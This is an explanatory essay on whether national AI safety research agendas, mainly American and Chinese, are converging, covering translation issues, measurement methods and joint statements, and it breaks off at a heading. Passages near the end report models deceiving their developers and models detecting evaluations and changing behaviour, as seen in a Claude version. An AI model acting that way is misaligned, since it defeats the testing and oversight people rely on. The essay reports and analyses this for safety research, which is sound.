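# Are National AI Safety Research Agendas Converging? How to Measure It and What the Evidence Shows

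## The claim that countries agree on AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. For example, such a system might help an attacker build a biological weapon, or it might act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, which researchers call loss of control. Groups in many countries study these problems. The United States and China build the most advanced systems and are rivals, yet scientists and officials from both often say they agree on what safety research should work on.

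A research agenda is the set of problems a community works on and the weight it gives to each, as reflected in its papers, funding and plans. Agendas converge when they become more similar over time. Similarity at a single moment is weaker evidence of convergence, because two agendas may always have been similar or may have been closer a year earlier.

### The claim and its critics

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, made an early version of the claim in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It saw "a growing convergence of views" among major powers compared with early 2023. Its diplomatic evidence was that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks from a British summit in November 2023, had issued a joint statement on AI governance with France, and was pursuing talks with the United States. Matt Sheehan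 of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, looked instead at what Chinese scientists and party leaders were writing. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Sheehan found "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concern about extreme risks.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed safety commitments that closely resembled those made by mostly Western developers at a summit in Seoul that May. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, called this a "surprising consensus" but noted that the Seoul text centred on red lines that a model must not cross, and the Chinese text did not. Six months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, read a report by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on the risks of about 20 models. Clark (2025),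 in *Import AI 422*, found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks it covered and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss when they release a model.

The broadest statement of agreement is about research priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a second meeting with participants from 13 countries led to a new edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a "high level of expert agreement" across companies, countries and institutions.

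These writers did not all describe the same thing. Concordia AI wrote about diplomacy, Sheehan about the opinions of scientists and party leaders, Singer about company pledges, Clark about the contents of one report, and Casper and Mindermann about a list of research topics. Only Concordia AI and Sheehan compared an earlier date with a later one. The statements are also not fully independent. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, Concordia AI was a partner in the risk report that Clark read. Concordia AI's staff also include a lead writer and a steering committee member of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Contributors to the Consensus took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government.

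Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and political language, wrote in 2025 of an "imagined convergence". Colville's main evidence is a set of standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list of risks. Sample questions co-written by one of the drafting bodies treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 commitments contributed to these standards. When these companies promise "red-teaming", which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour to find its weaknesses, they may partly mean checking the model's politics.

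In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville discussed China's motives. According to an official commentary, one purpose of a newer Chinese safety framework is to win international trust so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Colville does not deny that some Chinese scientists sincerely want cooperation, but doubts that they can push against the government's priorities.

Much of this is compatible with what Clark found, because Colville was describing rules that a chatbot must satisfy before its launch in China, while Clark was describing a research report. Clark noted that the Shanghai report contained no political tests, and Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones. The two accounts differ on the company pledges, where the same signature can be read either way. The regulator's concerns have widened since Colville wrote. In September 2026, Concordia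 AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

### One word for safety and security

Part of the dispute comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists keep apart. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign has a safety problem, while one that a hacker can steer has a security problem that may become a safety problem. Zhao points to the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. English readers saw a change of mission, but a literal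 Chinese translation uses the same word in both names. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to write *anbao* (安保) for security and keep *anquan* for safety.

Chinese officials also use *anquan* for content security, the control of politically sensitive material. A Chinese document with "AI safety" in its English title may therefore be a study of loss of control, a guide to protecting servers or a rule about censorship. CSET's *Translation Snapshot: Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, covers national standards that reflect leaders' worries about output the Communist Party finds objectionable.

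Not every mention of *anquan* refers to censorship. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while AI-generated content came up in a different section. Sheehan concluded from this context that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though which threats remained unclear. When the context doesn't settle the meaning, careful translators write "safety/security".

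### Four things that can converge

Countries can converge in the problems their researchers choose, the methods they use, the standards that regulators and industry adopt, and the commitments that companies and governments keep. Convergence in one of these areas does not guarantee convergence in another. For instance, two laboratories may both study whether models deceive people, but if one asks the model written questions and the other watches it work in a simulated office, their scores are not directly comparable.

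In the summer of 2025, how closely China matched other countries varied widely across research problems, methods, standards and commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was studying nearly the same problems as American developers. It had also borrowed some of its methods from abroad. AI Frontiers notes that it used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and Clark notes that it reused an experimental set-up from Anthropic and the American non-profit Redwood Research. China's national standards for chatbots, however, still gave priority to political content. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance in the rest of the world was patchy.

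A shared list of topics doesn't show that countries agree on which problems matter most, because two countries may name the same risks and still put most of their research money and people into different ones. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking concerned policy rather than research, but countries can also rank risks differently when they set research budgets.

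### The main families of research problem

Alignment is the attempt to give AI systems the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining what happens inside it. Robustness work aims to keep systems behaving well under disturbance or attack, such as hidden instructions on a web page meant to hijack an AI agent. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and tends to do, especially whether it has dangerous abilities. Misuse prevention means stopping people from using AI to do harm, for instance by filtering weapons-related material out of training data. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs so that people can step in when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that the other measures don't prevent, including by fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic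 DNA.

Casper and Mindermann gave societal resilience its own section only in 2026, after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had exposed the limits of prevention. Researchers also divide the families differently. Concordia AI's 2024 report classed evaluation and interpretability as kinds of monitoring, and put misuse in cyberattacks and science under "systemic safety", along with watermarking and deepfake detection. The Singapore document puts evaluation under risk assessment, and monitoring under control after deployment. Anyone comparing two countries has to classify both sets of papers by the same scheme, because differences in classification would otherwise look like differences in research.

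### The communities compared

Most of the available data concern the United States and China, with thinner evidence on the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India. A national research community consists of the researchers at a country's institutions, whatever their citizenship, so a Chinese engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco belongs to the American community. Some groups are hard to classify under this rule. The 11 key Chinese safety groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024 included Microsoft's Asian research arm and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers based in the United States.

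The table shows a selection from the contributor list of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which gives a rough idea of the kinds of organisation involved in each country. A dash means that the list includes no organisation of that kind from that country, though the country may still have some.

| Community | Companies | Universities | Non-profits and similar groups | State or state-backed bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
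| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta | UC Berkeley, Harvard | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI | – |
| China | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang | Concordia AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Oxford, Cambridge | GovAI | AI Security Institute |
| European Union | – | – | SaferAI | EU AI Office, INRIA (France) |
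| Singapore | NCS, Knovel Engineering | National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Japan | – | – | – | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | – | – | – | Korea AI Safety Institute |
| India | – | – | Digital Futures Lab | Ministry of Electronics and IT |

No contributor listed an American government body as an affiliation. The table also doesn't show how unevenly the work is distributed within each country. In 2024 Sheehan found that much Chinese research on frontier safety came from leading universities and relatively little from the big AI companies, while American companies published a lot. This affects any comparison of papers, because company researchers can study their own unreleased models and may have commercial reasons to keep results private. The Chinese pattern may be changing, as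 Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026.

### Why the answer matters

Joint research is easiest where both sides already want to solve the same problem and lose little by sharing the solution. Casper and Mindermann compare such cases to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. A shared list of problems is enough to find candidates for joint research.

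Mutual recognition of tests, under which authorities in one country accept results from another, requires much more, because regulators could hardly accept a foreign result without agreeing on how to run the test and what counts as a pass. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised the idea of mutual recognition in March 2026 at the first meeting of a new AI safety group within China's main standards body for the field, as AI Safety in China reported. Regulators are still some way from the agreement it would need. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes American and Chinese tests as new and largely unstandardised, and notes that models keep changing after release.

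Governments can waste a negotiation if they misjudge how much they agree. Singer recounts that when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI. Just before they met, Singer argued that such talks now had a better chance because China had also begun to test for extreme risks, and recommended starting with how to test models. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also proposes joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing. But trust is still low. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, notes that Washington is unsure of China's aims and that Chinese state media accuse the United States of confusing AI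 safety with a blockade.

Agreement may also matter less than its advocates think. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the two countries need to get better at building AI safely far more than they need to do the same things. Under this approach, called "AI safety in parallel", each government acts in its own interest and shares limited information about threats and good practice. Each side still needs to know what the other is working on, because leaders without that information will assume that their rival is neglecting safety to win the race.

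## How convergence can be measured

Political scientists have long asked whether countries' policies are growing more alike, and much of their method also applies to research. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the question, Knill (2005) defines policy convergence as growing similarity over time, which is also what agenda convergence means. Under Knill's definition, two countries can converge because one copied the other, or without either knowing what the other was doing. For research agendas, we compare topic shares instead of policies. A topic share is the fraction of a community's safety papers that deal with a given problem.

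### Shrinking spread, catching up and a common model

The usual test of convergence is whether the spread between countries shrinks. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure spread by the standard deviation, which is large when countries lie far from their average and small when they cluster around it. They treat movement of the average separately. Suppose 10% of one country's safety papers and 30% of another's deal with AI agents, and a few years later the figures are 30% and 50%. Both shares have risen, but the gap is still 20 percentage points. Holzinger and Knill class this as common movement without convergence.

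Another test is whether the country that started behind is catching up, meaning it changes faster than the leader. This can happen without the spread shrinking. If the country at 10% jumps to 50% while the other stays at 30%, it has overtaken the leader, but the gap is again 20 points. Researchers can also measure convergence by whether countries move closer to a common model, such as the practice of a leading country or a list of priorities from an international meeting.

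Agendas can converge by one of these tests but not by another. Smith (2024) surveyed research on whether countries' incomes converge and concluded that "the different measures are measuring different things". The result also depends on which countries are compared. Holzinger and Knill point out that a subgroup may converge on a position far from everyone else's, which can widen the spread across all countries. For example, American and British agendas could become more alike while both moved away from China's. Calling this "convergence" without naming the two countries would be misleading.

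### Adopting the form without the practice

Organisations with similar documents can do different work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations depend on outsiders for money, permission and trust, and outsiders judge them partly by whether they have the expected departments, rules and vocabulary. An organisation therefore gains from adopting these even if its daily work stays the same. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

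A frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and responding when they cross risk thresholds, could work in the same way. So could a new AI safety institute, a state-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI. If investors, customers and foreign governments all expect them, companies and ministries will converge on them even where the work behind them differs. Meyer and Rowan's theory explains why an organization might adopt them in name only, but only evidence about practice can show whether a particular company or government has done so.

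*Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt, 2001) divides convergence into four stages. People in different countries start using the same concepts, authorities decide to adopt the same reforms, organisations begin to work in more similar ways, and finally the results become more alike. The process can stop at any stage. Britain, France, Belgium and Italy all adopted citizen's charters (sets of promises about public services) between 1991 and 1993, so a list of government decisions would show them converging. But the Italian charter had so little effect that it needed a relaunch in 1995, and surveys in 1998 indicated that most Italians could not remember hearing of it.

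Different kinds of evidence suit different stages of convergence. Joint statements on AI safety are evidence of convergence in talk, and company frameworks are evidence of convergence in decisions. Research papers are closer to evidence of convergence in practice, because a group has to do some work before it can write one.

Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, found a similar gap between form and detail in environmental policy. Across 40 policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000, convergence scored 0.27 on whether countries had a given policy, but only 0.12 on the exact limits they set. Two governments may both restrict the zinc that factories release into rivers but permit very different amounts. Similarly, two AI companies may both promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous but set different thresholds for "too dangerous".

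### Agenda distance

Agenda distance turns the difference between two communities' topic shares into a single number:

agenda distance = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the shares of community A's and community B's papers that are on topic 1, and so on up to topic n. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, whichever community has the larger share. Each community's shares add up to 1, so if A has a larger share than B on some topics, it must have a smaller share on others. Halving the sum avoids counting the same difference twice. The distance is 0 when the agendas are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common. It equals the fraction of one community's papers that would have to change topic for its shares to match the other community's.

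The table gives an invented example with four topics.

| Topic | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | Gap, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 2 | Gap, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Half the sum of the gaps | | | **0.40** | | | **0.20** |

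The distance halved, so the agendas converged. Applying the formula to one community at two dates gives the distance it moved. A's shares changed by 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0.15, so A moved 0.15. B's shares changed by 0.05 on topics 1 and 3 and not on the others, so B moved 0.05.

A did three-quarters of the moving, which could mean that A was following B or that both were moving toward a shared outside model. Suppose an international body had recommended an even split, with 0.25 for each topic. A's distance from that split fell from 0.20 to 0.05, and B's fell from 0.20 to 0.15, so both communities may have been moving toward it without paying any attention to each other.

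How a researcher divides up the topics can also create or remove a finding of convergence. Merging topic 1 with topic 4, and topic 2 with topic 3, leaves two broad topics. Each community then splits its papers evenly between them in year 1, and 0.55 to 0.45 in year 2. The distance is 0 in both years, so no difference or convergence is visible. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 instead leaves the distances at 0.40 in year 1 and 0.20 in year 2. A merger hides differences when it combines a topic that makes up a larger share of A's papers than of B's with one where the reverse is true. For example, if one country specialised in evaluation and the other in interpretability, Concordia AI's broad category of monitoring would hide the difference.

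The worst case is changing the classification scheme between years. A researcher who sorted the year 1 papers into four topics and the year 2 papers into the two broad ones would record a fall from 0.40 to 0 that came from the change in categories. It is safer to fix the categories before seeing any results and then repeat the calculation with a second scheme.

Small samples also make agendas look more different than they are. Suppose two communities have the same agenda, with a quarter of their work on each of four topics. If a researcher draws 20 papers at random from each, the distance between the samples will average about 0.22 by chance alone. With 2,000 papers from each, the average is about 0.02. A young field that grows from dozens of papers to thousands will therefore appear to converge even if nobody changes topic. Drawing samples of the same size in both years removes most of this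 effect.

Measures of overlap are also sensitive to how much each country publishes. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the keywords of Chinese and American AI papers. The number of shared keywords rises as both countries publish more, so the paper divided it by the number of distinct keywords across both lists, a ratio known as Jaccard similarity. This ratio counts a keyword that appears in one paper as much as one that appears in a thousand, whereas agenda distance would reflect the difference.

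Topics that neither community studies don't affect agenda distance, because both shares are zero. With yes-or-no checklists, researchers must decide whether two countries that both lack a policy count as similar. When Holzinger counted such pairs as similar, overall similarity fell from 0.82 in 1970 to 0.74 in 2000. When Holzinger counted them as dissimilar, it rose from 0.03 to 0.65. Holzinger prefers the second method because countries were plainly adopting the same set of policies over those years. Anyone who counts AI safety institutes faces the same choice, since no country had one a few years ago.

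### The observed-to-expected ratio

Two communities can have identical agendas and never work together. Researchers measure contact by counting joint papers or citations, but raw counts depend heavily on how much each country publishes. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italian colleagues and 52 with Tunisian ones, yet France accounted for about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*).

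The observed-to-expected ratio corrects for size. It compares the number of joint papers with the number that would result if partners were chosen at random:

expected joint papers = (papers with an author in A × papers with an author in B) ÷ all papers

ratio = observed joint papers ÷ expected joint papers

In an invented field of 1,000 papers, 400 have an author in A, 300 have an author in B and 30 have authors in both. Under random mixing, 40% of B's 300 papers, or 120, would also have an author in A. The ratio of actual to expected joint papers is 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25. Some years later the field has 2,000 papers, of which 700 have an author in A, 800 have an author in B and 40 have authors in both. The expected number is now 280, so the ratio has fallen to 0.14.

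The number of joint papers rose by a third while integration fell. Joint papers also fell as a share of each side's output, from 7.5% to 5.7% for A and from 10% to 5% for B. An official could announce record cooperation in the same year that a critic described the two communities as growing less connected, and both would be telling the truth.

The same method works for citations. If B produced 30% of the papers available to cite, and A's papers contain 10,000 references, about 3,000 of them would go to B if citation were random. Researchers can also look for home bias, the tendency to cite one's own country more than its volume or quality would predict, by applying the calculation to A's references to its own work.

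Random mixing is a crude baseline. Scientists tend to write with people who work in the same building or share their language, funder or former supervisor, and single-author papers cannot be joint. Most pairs of countries will therefore score below 1, and a ratio of 0.25 does not prove that politics is keeping two communities apart. The ratio is more informative when compared with the same pair's ratio in earlier years or with the ratios of other pairs.

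Papers from third countries also affect the ratio. If the researcher in the first example had used a database with 1,000 more papers, all from third countries, the expected number of joint papers would have been 60 and the ratio 0.50, even though A's and B's papers were the same.

Gallo and colleagues used a more demanding baseline. For each year, they generated 500 random versions of the international collaboration network that preserved, on average, each country's number of partner countries and total volume of international collaboration. They then calculated how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers was above or below the random average. By this test, American and Chinese researchers collaborated less than expected, and the shortfall became more significant over time.

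This baseline might miss a country cutting back its joint work with every partner equally, because the expected numbers would fall along with the real ones. The simple ratio would show the cutback if the country's total output held steady. The choice of baseline also changed some results. In the main analysis, Australia moved closer to China but not to the United States, while after a correction for random variation it moved closer to both.

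### Rival explanations of a falling distance

Even a well-measured fall in agenda distance has several possible causes. In *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991), Colin Bennett warned against assuming that similar policies must have an international cause, and Holzinger and Knill repeat the warning. Four explanations matter most for safety research, and more than one may be true at once.

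**Influence.** Researchers in B may have learned from researchers in A, or the reverse. Holzinger and Knill distinguish several ways this happens between governments. One government may study another's solution to a shared problem, experts from several countries may develop a solution together, or a government may copy what is common elsewhere to avoid standing out. If A's research influenced B's, B's topic shares should shift after A's, B's new papers should cite A's work or reuse its code, and the first researchers in B to change topic should be those with contacts in A. Contact can also keep agendas apart, because people sometimes study a foreign programme and decide against it, so an unchanged distance between agendas doesn't prove that the two groups are isolated.

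**A common response.** Holzinger and Knill compare a common response to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm, because everyone is reacting to the rain rather than copying each other. New AI models can have the same effect. When developers release agents that browse the web and run programs, researchers everywhere have the same new failures to study. A common response should appear in both communities at about the same time, soon after the release, and also in countries that have little contact with either. The best test would be a model available in A but not in B. If researchers in B take up the new topic anyway, without access to any similar model, the idea probably reached them through other people's work.

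**Changed labels.** Authors may rename what they already do. Meyer and Rowan observed that the right label can turn an activity into a valued service, and the label "AI safety" now helps researchers win grants and attention. A group that spent years making image classifiers resistant to tampering can describe the same experiments as safety research. The double meaning of *anquan* makes relabelling easier when someone chooses an English title. To detect relabelling, a researcher can remove titles and keywords and ask readers to classify each paper by its experiments alone. If the distance falls when authors' keywords define the topics but not when the blind readers' classifications do, only the vocabulary has converged.

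**Selection.** The distance may fall because the set of people in the data has changed. For example, a database may add Chinese journals, or a company may stop publishing. English-language conferences create a subtler bias, because reviewers from one research culture select the foreign papers and may favor those that resemble their own work. Researchers can check for changes in the sample by repeating the calculation with only the institutions and venues present in both years. If the fall disappears, it came from institutions or venues entering or leaving the data. Researchers must then find out whether the community itself changed, as when a country opens new safety laboratories, or only the data's coverage of it.

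Holzinger shows that one or two countries can determine whether a sample appears to converge or diverge. Among 17 European and other countries with limits on sulphur in gas oil, the spread of the limits relative to their average rose from 0.77 in 1990 to 0.98 in 2000. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18. For nitrogen oxides from cars, removing Hungary and Ireland turned convergence into divergence. Comparisons of AI safety research involve far fewer countries, and a handful of laboratories may write a large share of each country's papers.

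Statistics alone can rarely show which explanation is right. Countries watch one another, so they are not independent observations, a difficulty known as Galton's problem (Braun and Gilardi, 2006). With two main countries and only a few years of data, there is also little to correlate. Dated evidence of who read, cited, funded or hired whom is often more useful than another year of data on topic shares.

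### Why AI research as a whole is a needed comparison

Safety research is part of AI research, which may be converging as a whole for reasons unrelated to safety. Min and colleagues found signs of this in about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. For each year of purely American papers, they identified the year in which purely Chinese papers had the most similar topics. For American papers from 2000 to 2009, the closest match came on average 5.6 years later. The delay then shrank and had disappeared by 2018.

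Min and colleagues interpreted the delay as evidence that Chinese researchers had been imitating American ones. A lag is better evidence of influence than similarity alone, though a country with fewer computers and trained people might also reach the same topics later on its own. The disappearance of the lag may be partly an artifact of the data, which ended in 2019, so the method could not have found a delay of more than one year for American papers from 2018. Still, if AI research topics in general were converging, some convergence in safety research would be unsurprising.

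Comparing safety with AI research as a whole helps show whether convergence is specific to safety. Suppose agenda distance in safety fell from 0.40 to 0.20. If the distance across all AI research also halved, the fall in safety needs no separate explanation. If the wider distance stayed at 0.40, the cause was probably particular to safety, such as joint meetings or shared alarm about new models. If the wider distance fell to 0.10, safety research converged less than the field as a whole. Joint papers need the same comparison, because a low ratio in safety is weak evidence of a divide specific to safety if the two countries' ratio is equally low in computer vision.

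Individual subfields can depart from the general pattern, so studying only one cannot show which of its trends are specific to it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Academic influence grew and ideas spread faster in all five subfields they examined, but collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning while remaining strong in web search and information retrieval.

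The comparison is fair only if the two sets of topics are about equally narrow. If a researcher divides safety into 40 narrow problems and the rest of AI into five broad subfields, the distance between two countries will tend to be smaller for the rest of AI, whatever the countries are working on.

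## Joint statements and international consensus reports

Since 2023, governments and scientists have issued joint texts on AI safety. These are the most visible evidence that countries agree, and also the easiest to produce. In Pollitt's terms, they are evidence of convergence in talk and sometimes in decisions, but not in practice. How strong the evidence from each text is depends on who signed it, who drafted it and what happened to objections.

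### What governments have signed

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain (AI Safety Summit, 2023). The governments attributed the most serious risks to misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They left policy to each country and expected approaches to differ with national circumstances. The Declaration contains no budget or list of research problems.

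Six months later, a smaller group went into more detail. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to promote cooperation on safety research. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they planned to make their technical methods compatible, exchange or jointly create evaluations and data sets, and share information about models' capabilities and risks. China was not part of this group, or of the 27 countries that issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) with the EU the next day, although 25 of those 27 had been at Bletchley.

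The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with about 60 other countries and organisations, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement included praise for the earlier summits' work on safety but dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use.

Both rivals then endorsed the declaration from a February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described it as a nonbinding agreement on inclusive, human-centric development. The declaration included voluntary initiatives, one of them to pool AI research capabilities, but no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Endorsements later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on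 AI Impact* (2026).

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Content on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support for a network on frontier safety research |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Compatible methods, shared evaluations and data |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Little on safety research |
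| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary pooling of research capabilities |

The signatures show no steady convergence or divergence. The United States and China both signed in 2023 and 2026, but the earlier text was about severe risks from frontier systems and the later one was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. China did not sign the text with the most detail on research methods. Drafters can often win more signatures by making a text vaguer, so a long list of signatories may mean only that they agreed to little.

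A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret. The American government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the new administration, which objected to what it saw as excessive regulation, declined to sign in Paris. That decision did not cause American researchers to change topics.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Officials tend to call both cooperation. The paper classes the Seoul ministers' statement as coordination and a joint test of a model by the American and British safety institutes as collaboration. By this definition, all the governments' statements are coordination, which leaves each country free to continue its existing research.

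### What scientists have signed

Scientists have gone further than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings, mostly of Western and Chinese researchers. Their conveners are Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and two computer scientists in China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. At the first meeting, in October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, such as that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification, the ways to check whether developers and states keep their promises.

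The Shanghai statement of July 2025 came after experiments in which models deceived their developers. The signatories asked governments to require developers to provide evidence of safety before deployment and to agree on red lines that others can verify. They asked researchers to work in the near term on detecting deception and later on systems that are safe by design.

The one-third figure from 2023 is unusual because it specifies a share of funding, whereas most joint texts only name problems. But it splits funding between safety and other AI research, not among the problems within safety.

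The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, without making demands. Bengio chairs it, and governments nominate experts to advise its writers. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim edition of May 2024 as the work of 30 countries, including the United States and China, along with the EU and the United Nations. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

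The report describes an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early against an emerging risk may waste effort on a false alarm, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Two governments could therefore accept every finding in the report and still disagree about when to act, or about which uncertain risk to fund research on first.

### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus* comes closest to a joint research agenda. The first edition (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a one-day meeting in April 2025. The second followed a two-day meeting in May 2026, and the number of countries represented rose from 11 to 13. Both cover technical research on general-purpose AI and leave out policy research.

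The 2025 edition had three pillars. Risk assessment covers estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth.

| Pillar | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
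| Risk assessment | Seven sections, including separate ones on dangerous capabilities and on precise measurement | Five sections, with dangerous capabilities inside a broad one on evaluations |
| Development | Specification, design, verification | Specification, design, verification |
| Control | Monitoring of AI systems, monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, societal resilience | Monitoring and intervention, control of highly capable systems |
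| Societal resilience | Not a separate pillar | Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, incident response, infrastructure for AI agents |

The fourth pillar partly rearranges existing content. The 2025 edition already covered societal resilience and ecosystem monitoring (tracking where AI systems spread and how people use them) under its control pillar. A researcher who counted topics by pillar would find that control had shrunk and resilience was new, although much of the content had only moved. The 2026 pillar also corresponds to a chapter of that year's International AI Safety Report, so the new heading may have come from there.

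The priorities changed more than the structure did. Casper and Mindermann emphasise three developments from the intervening year.

Misuse had grown, especially in cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes. New models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. The research priorities include uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps with a task by comparing participants who use it with participants who don't. They also include tools that let defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it.

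Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove their safeguards, and developers cannot recall a model after release. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which texts about biological hazards were filtered out of a model's training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as safeguards added after training did. Methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge had done worse, because a few hundred steps of further training could undo them. The priorities are therefore better filtering, more durable methods of forgetting, and tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to be harmful before its release.

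Oversight had become harder because some models could tell when researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw so much of this in a version of Anthropic's Claude that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers had also started using AI internally to supervise other AI. Casper and Mindermann want tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and ways to check that the supervising systems are trustworthy.

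Researchers everywhere could see the events that prompted all of these additions, so the additions may reflect a common response to new models rather than influence between countries.

### How the drafters reached agreement

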